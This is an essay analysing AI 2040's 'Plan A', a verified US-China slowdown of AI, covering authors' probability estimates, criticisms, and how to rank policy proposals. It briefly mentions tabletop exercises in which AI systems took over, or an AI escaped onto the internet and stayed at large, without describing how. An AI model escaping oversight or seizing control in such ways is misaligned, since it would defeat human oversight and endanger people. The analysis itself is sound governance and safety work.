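In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development. Owners of large data centres declare their chips, each country inspects the other's sites, and nobody trains new models for about six months. Training then resumes in data centres whose research anyone in the world can follow, but customers' conversations with AI stay private. Development pauses again in 2035, when AI matches the best human experts in every field, so that researchers can work on alignment. Superintelligence, meaning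 AI better than the best humans at everything, arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

As a safeguard in case the agreement collapses, the plan calls for the United States to build its new data centres in Mongolia and China to build its own in Canada. Each country could easily seize the other's data centres, so the owners would probably destroy their chips first. Neither side could then race with the computing power it had built up during the agreement.

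80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports the authors' estimate that Plan A or something like it has a 5–20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it does happen. The chance that the plan happens and the world avoids catastrophe is therefore roughly 4% to 17% (0.05 × 0.85 to 0.20 × 0.85).

The 5–20% is the chance that Plan A is implemented, and the 15% concerns the plan's effect once it is in place. Someone deciding whether to advise a willing president to attempt the plan would need a third number, the chance that it would succeed if governments tried it.

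Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, an article for a Japanese consultancy, reproduces estimates from a supplement to the plan that come closer:

| AI 2040's plan | Chance that it happens (range across five authors) | Chance of avoiding a takeover if attempted from 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown with China | 3–15% | 72% |
| B: sabotage of China's AI programme | 8–15% | 50% |
| C+: American regulation without sabotage | 8–25% | 45% |
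| C: the leading company spends some of its lead | 10–20% | 40% |
| D: race at nearly full speed | 25–50% | 25% |

The last column is the work of one author, Eli Lifland, who wrote the supplement. He is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers but confident that Plan A is much better than B, C or D. The two columns rank the plans in nearly opposite order, so the plan the authors think would turn out best is also the one they think is least likely to be carried out.

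An attempt at Plan A could fail without causing a takeover, so the 72% still isn't the chance that governments would carry it out if they tried. But we can use it to make a rough guess at that chance. Suppose that a takeover is 15% likely if the agreement holds, and 75% likely if it fails and everyone races, as under Plan D. An attempt would then have to succeed about 78% of the time to give the 72% (0.78 × 0.85 + 0.22 × 0.25 ≈ 0.72). This calculation mixes two people's estimates, and Kokotajlo's 15% covers more than takeovers, so it mainly shows how the authors could work out the missing figure from their own beliefs.

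In Lawfare's *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2040 Plan A*, recorded on 3 August 2026, the host said that Kokotajlo had raised his odds for Plan A from 15% to 18% and cut his odds for Plan D from 30% to 20% after the attack on Hugging Face. The three-point change for Plan A is small compared with the disagreement among the authors, whose original estimates for that plan differed by a factor of five.

### Criticisms of Plan A

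Some critics doubt that anyone would try the plan. One reader in the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum thought much of it too strange to persuade politicians. Kokotajlo also considers several of its parts unlikely: a major deal with China, any rule that makes companies go much slower, and above all the full publication of research. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* criticizes plans that depend on long chains of conditions, and that criticism applies here. If each of those three parts had a 40% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all three would be about 6%.

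The deal might also fail after governments make it. Kokotajlo mentions that a war over Taiwan could end the inspections, even if the war had nothing to do with AI. His team has tested about ten versions of Plan A in tabletop exercises, with people playing governments, companies and AI systems. In roughly two of them, governments restricted computing power without making research public. Researchers then learned little about alignment, a new administration lifted the limits, and AI systems took over.

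The Plan A exercises went much better on average than those that began with a race. But they all started with the United States and China having informally agreed to a deal, so they are no evidence of how likely anyone is to try the plan. Ten games are also too few to estimate how often an attempt would succeed, though they are good for finding weaknesses.

A third group of critics accepts that the deal might hold but doubts it would keep people safe. Kokotajlo's own main worry is that regulators would approve a dangerous system by mistake, most likely in the first years, when they would have the least experience. A commenter on the AI Futures Project announcement objects that researchers could still share ideas freely, and that somebody might find an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. The commenter would restrict publication, as governments do with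 nuclear weapons research. Kokotajlo answers that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge how safe AI is, but he is open to them if there is political will for them.

The plan tries to slow progress in algorithms while computing power keeps growing. That makes a sudden breakthrough less likely but more dangerous, because there would be far more chips to run it on. Another commenter would instead restrict the supply of chips while algorithms improve, which might gain 15 to 30 years. One reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* argues that breakthroughs needing little compute have been rare. If so, one is unlikely in any single year, but the risk adds up over a plan that has to last more than a decade.

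Slowing down could also prove unnecessary. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten asked for more discussion of what happens if AI's ability to improve itself stalls. Governments would then have paid for inspections and delayed useful technology to prevent an explosion in abilities that would not have happened anyway.

### Three proposals in four orders

An invented example shows how a ranking can change with the quantity used to rank. A donor is considering a treaty that limits AI training, a law that puts outside evaluators in AI companies, and a target for interpretability research. Each measure's benefit is how much it would reduce risk if carried out, on a scale where the treaty scores 100.

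| Proposal | P(tried) | P(carried out given tried) | Chance of implementation | Benefit | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 100 | 5 |
| Evaluators required by law | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 15 | 6 |
| Interpretability target | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.19 | 40 | 7.6 |

The law ranks first by chance of success if tried and by chance of implementation. The treaty ranks first by benefit. The interpretability target ranks first by expected benefit, which is the chance of implementation multiplied by the benefit.

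None of these orders tells a campaigner where to spend the next year. Companies will almost certainly pursue the interpretability target anyway, so a campaign for it would change very little. What matters is the difference the campaigner can make:

Gain = increase in P(tried) × P(carried out | tried) × benefit

Suppose a year of campaigning would raise the chance of an attempt by 0.05 for the treaty, 0.05 for the law and 0.01 for the target.

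| Proposal | Calculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 0.05 × 0.5 × 100 | 2.5 |
| Evaluators required by law | 0.05 × 0.8 × 15 | 0.6 |
| Interpretability target | 0.01 × 0.2 × 40 | 0.08 |

The treaty now leads by a wide margin, although it has the lowest expected benefit of the three. An engineer or a research funder would rank the proposals differently, because they can improve the chance of success instead. If they could raise it by 0.05 for any one proposal, the gain would be 0.5 for the treaty, about 0.4 for the law and 1.9 for the target. The campaigner should therefore work on the treaty and the research funder on interpretability, even if they agree on every number in the table.

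### What the sums leave out

Small changes in the guesses can reverse the order. The target leads on expected benefit, but it would fall behind the law if its chance of success were 0.15 instead of 0.2. The treaty would lead if the chance that anyone tries it were 0.16 instead of 0.1. Nobody can estimate such figures that precisely. Kokotajlo says that people in Washington know what is politically feasible now but are bad at predicting what will be feasible in a few years, once AI has changed things. A ranking should therefore be dated and give a range for each figure, and a donor should take a proposal's lead seriously only if it holds across most of the range.

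The campaigner's ranking seems more robust, since the treaty's gain is about four times the law's. But, as in the example of the 1,000 governments, the additional attempts may succeed less often than the usual ones. If only 10% of the additional attempts at a treaty succeeded, the treaty's gain would be 0.05 × 0.1 × 100 = 0.5, slightly less than the law's.

A campaign can also provoke a backlash. If legislators came to see all AI safety proposals as steps towards a ban, the treaty campaign would lower the chance that they attempt the law. Each percentage point off that chance subtracts 0.12, so it would have to fall from 50% to about 29% to cancel the treaty's gain of 2.5. A fall that large from one year's campaign seems unlikely, but several smaller effects could add up. According to Lawfare, the researcher Richard Ngo worries about a subtler harm. He thinks that AI 2040, by discussing a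 race with China so much, reinforces the idea that there is a race to win. Kokotajlo concedes that Ngo may be right.

Proposals can also compete for the same people. The treaty and the law would both need people who can examine advanced models, and there are few of them. If preparing for the treaty took enough evaluators away from the law to cut its chance of success from 0.8 to 0.6, the law's expected benefit would fall from 6 to 4.5, cancelling more than half of the campaigner's gain.

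If the law instead trained evaluators who later made the treaty easier to enforce, it should be credited with some of the treaty's benefit. If it raised the treaty's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.7, the treaty's expected benefit would rise from 5 to 7 whenever the law was in force. Because the law is in force 40% of the time, this would add 0.8 to its expected benefit.

Shared causes of failure matter to anyone backing more than one proposal. A government hostile to regulation would probably reject both the treaty and the law, whereas interpretability depends mostly on discoveries. A donor who backs only the law has a 60% chance of ending up with nothing. Also backing the treaty would not reduce that chance if the treaty could succeed only where the law did. If the donor added the interpretability target instead, the chance would fall to about 49%, provided that target's success was independent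 of the law's.

The table also gives each measure a fixed benefit, whatever leads governments to try it. In three or four of the roughly 100 tabletop exercises that Kokotajlo's team has run, governments shut down AI development and began to rebuild it under international control because an AI had escaped onto the internet. The AI was still at large when those games ended. If governments are most likely to attempt a treaty after something has gone badly wrong, the treaty's benefit may be much lower than the 100 in the table.

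### The best plan or the likeliest

Kokotajlo describes a compromise between choosing the best plan and choosing the likeliest. AI 2040 considers only recommendations that governments could imaginably adopt, and among those it chooses the ones it considers best, even if others are more likely. This excludes unrealistic plans without letting today's politics decide everything. But it treats a plan with a 5% chance of adoption the same as one with a 50% chance, as long as both are imaginable.

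The figures that Hamamoto reproduces allow a more exact test. Moving one percentage point of probability from the race to Plan A would raise the chance of avoiding a takeover by 0.47 points (72% minus 25%, times 0.01). Moving that point to American regulation instead would raise the chance by 0.20 points. Plan A is therefore the better cause unless shifting a point to it is more than about 2.4 times as hard as shifting one to regulation. It could well be that hard, since Plan A needs the Chinese government as well as the American one, but nobody has measured the difficulty of either shift.

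The more plausible proposal is sometimes also the better one. Kokotajlo now wishes the scenario had shown the United States regulating its own companies first and then asking China to do the same. He considers this both more plausible and a better strategy, because China would take an offer more seriously from a country that had already made sacrifices. Regulating first would also provide some protection immediately, even if negotiations dragged on. The AI Futures Project published proposals for domestic regulation in August 2026, less than a month after the plan, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee in September.

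A measure that is likely to be carried out can still fail to lead to anything better. Politicians who have signed a voluntary accord may feel that they have dealt with the problem, and be less willing to pass a law. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who helped to write AI 2040, recalls Kokotajlo's idea that the plan should serve as a minimum standard for other proposals, however likely the plan itself is to happen. When a politician proposes a retraining programme or a ban on data centres, voters can ask where the proposal is meant to lead and whether that is at least as good as Plan A. A law to train evaluators does fairly well on this test, because an international agreement would need people with the same skills.
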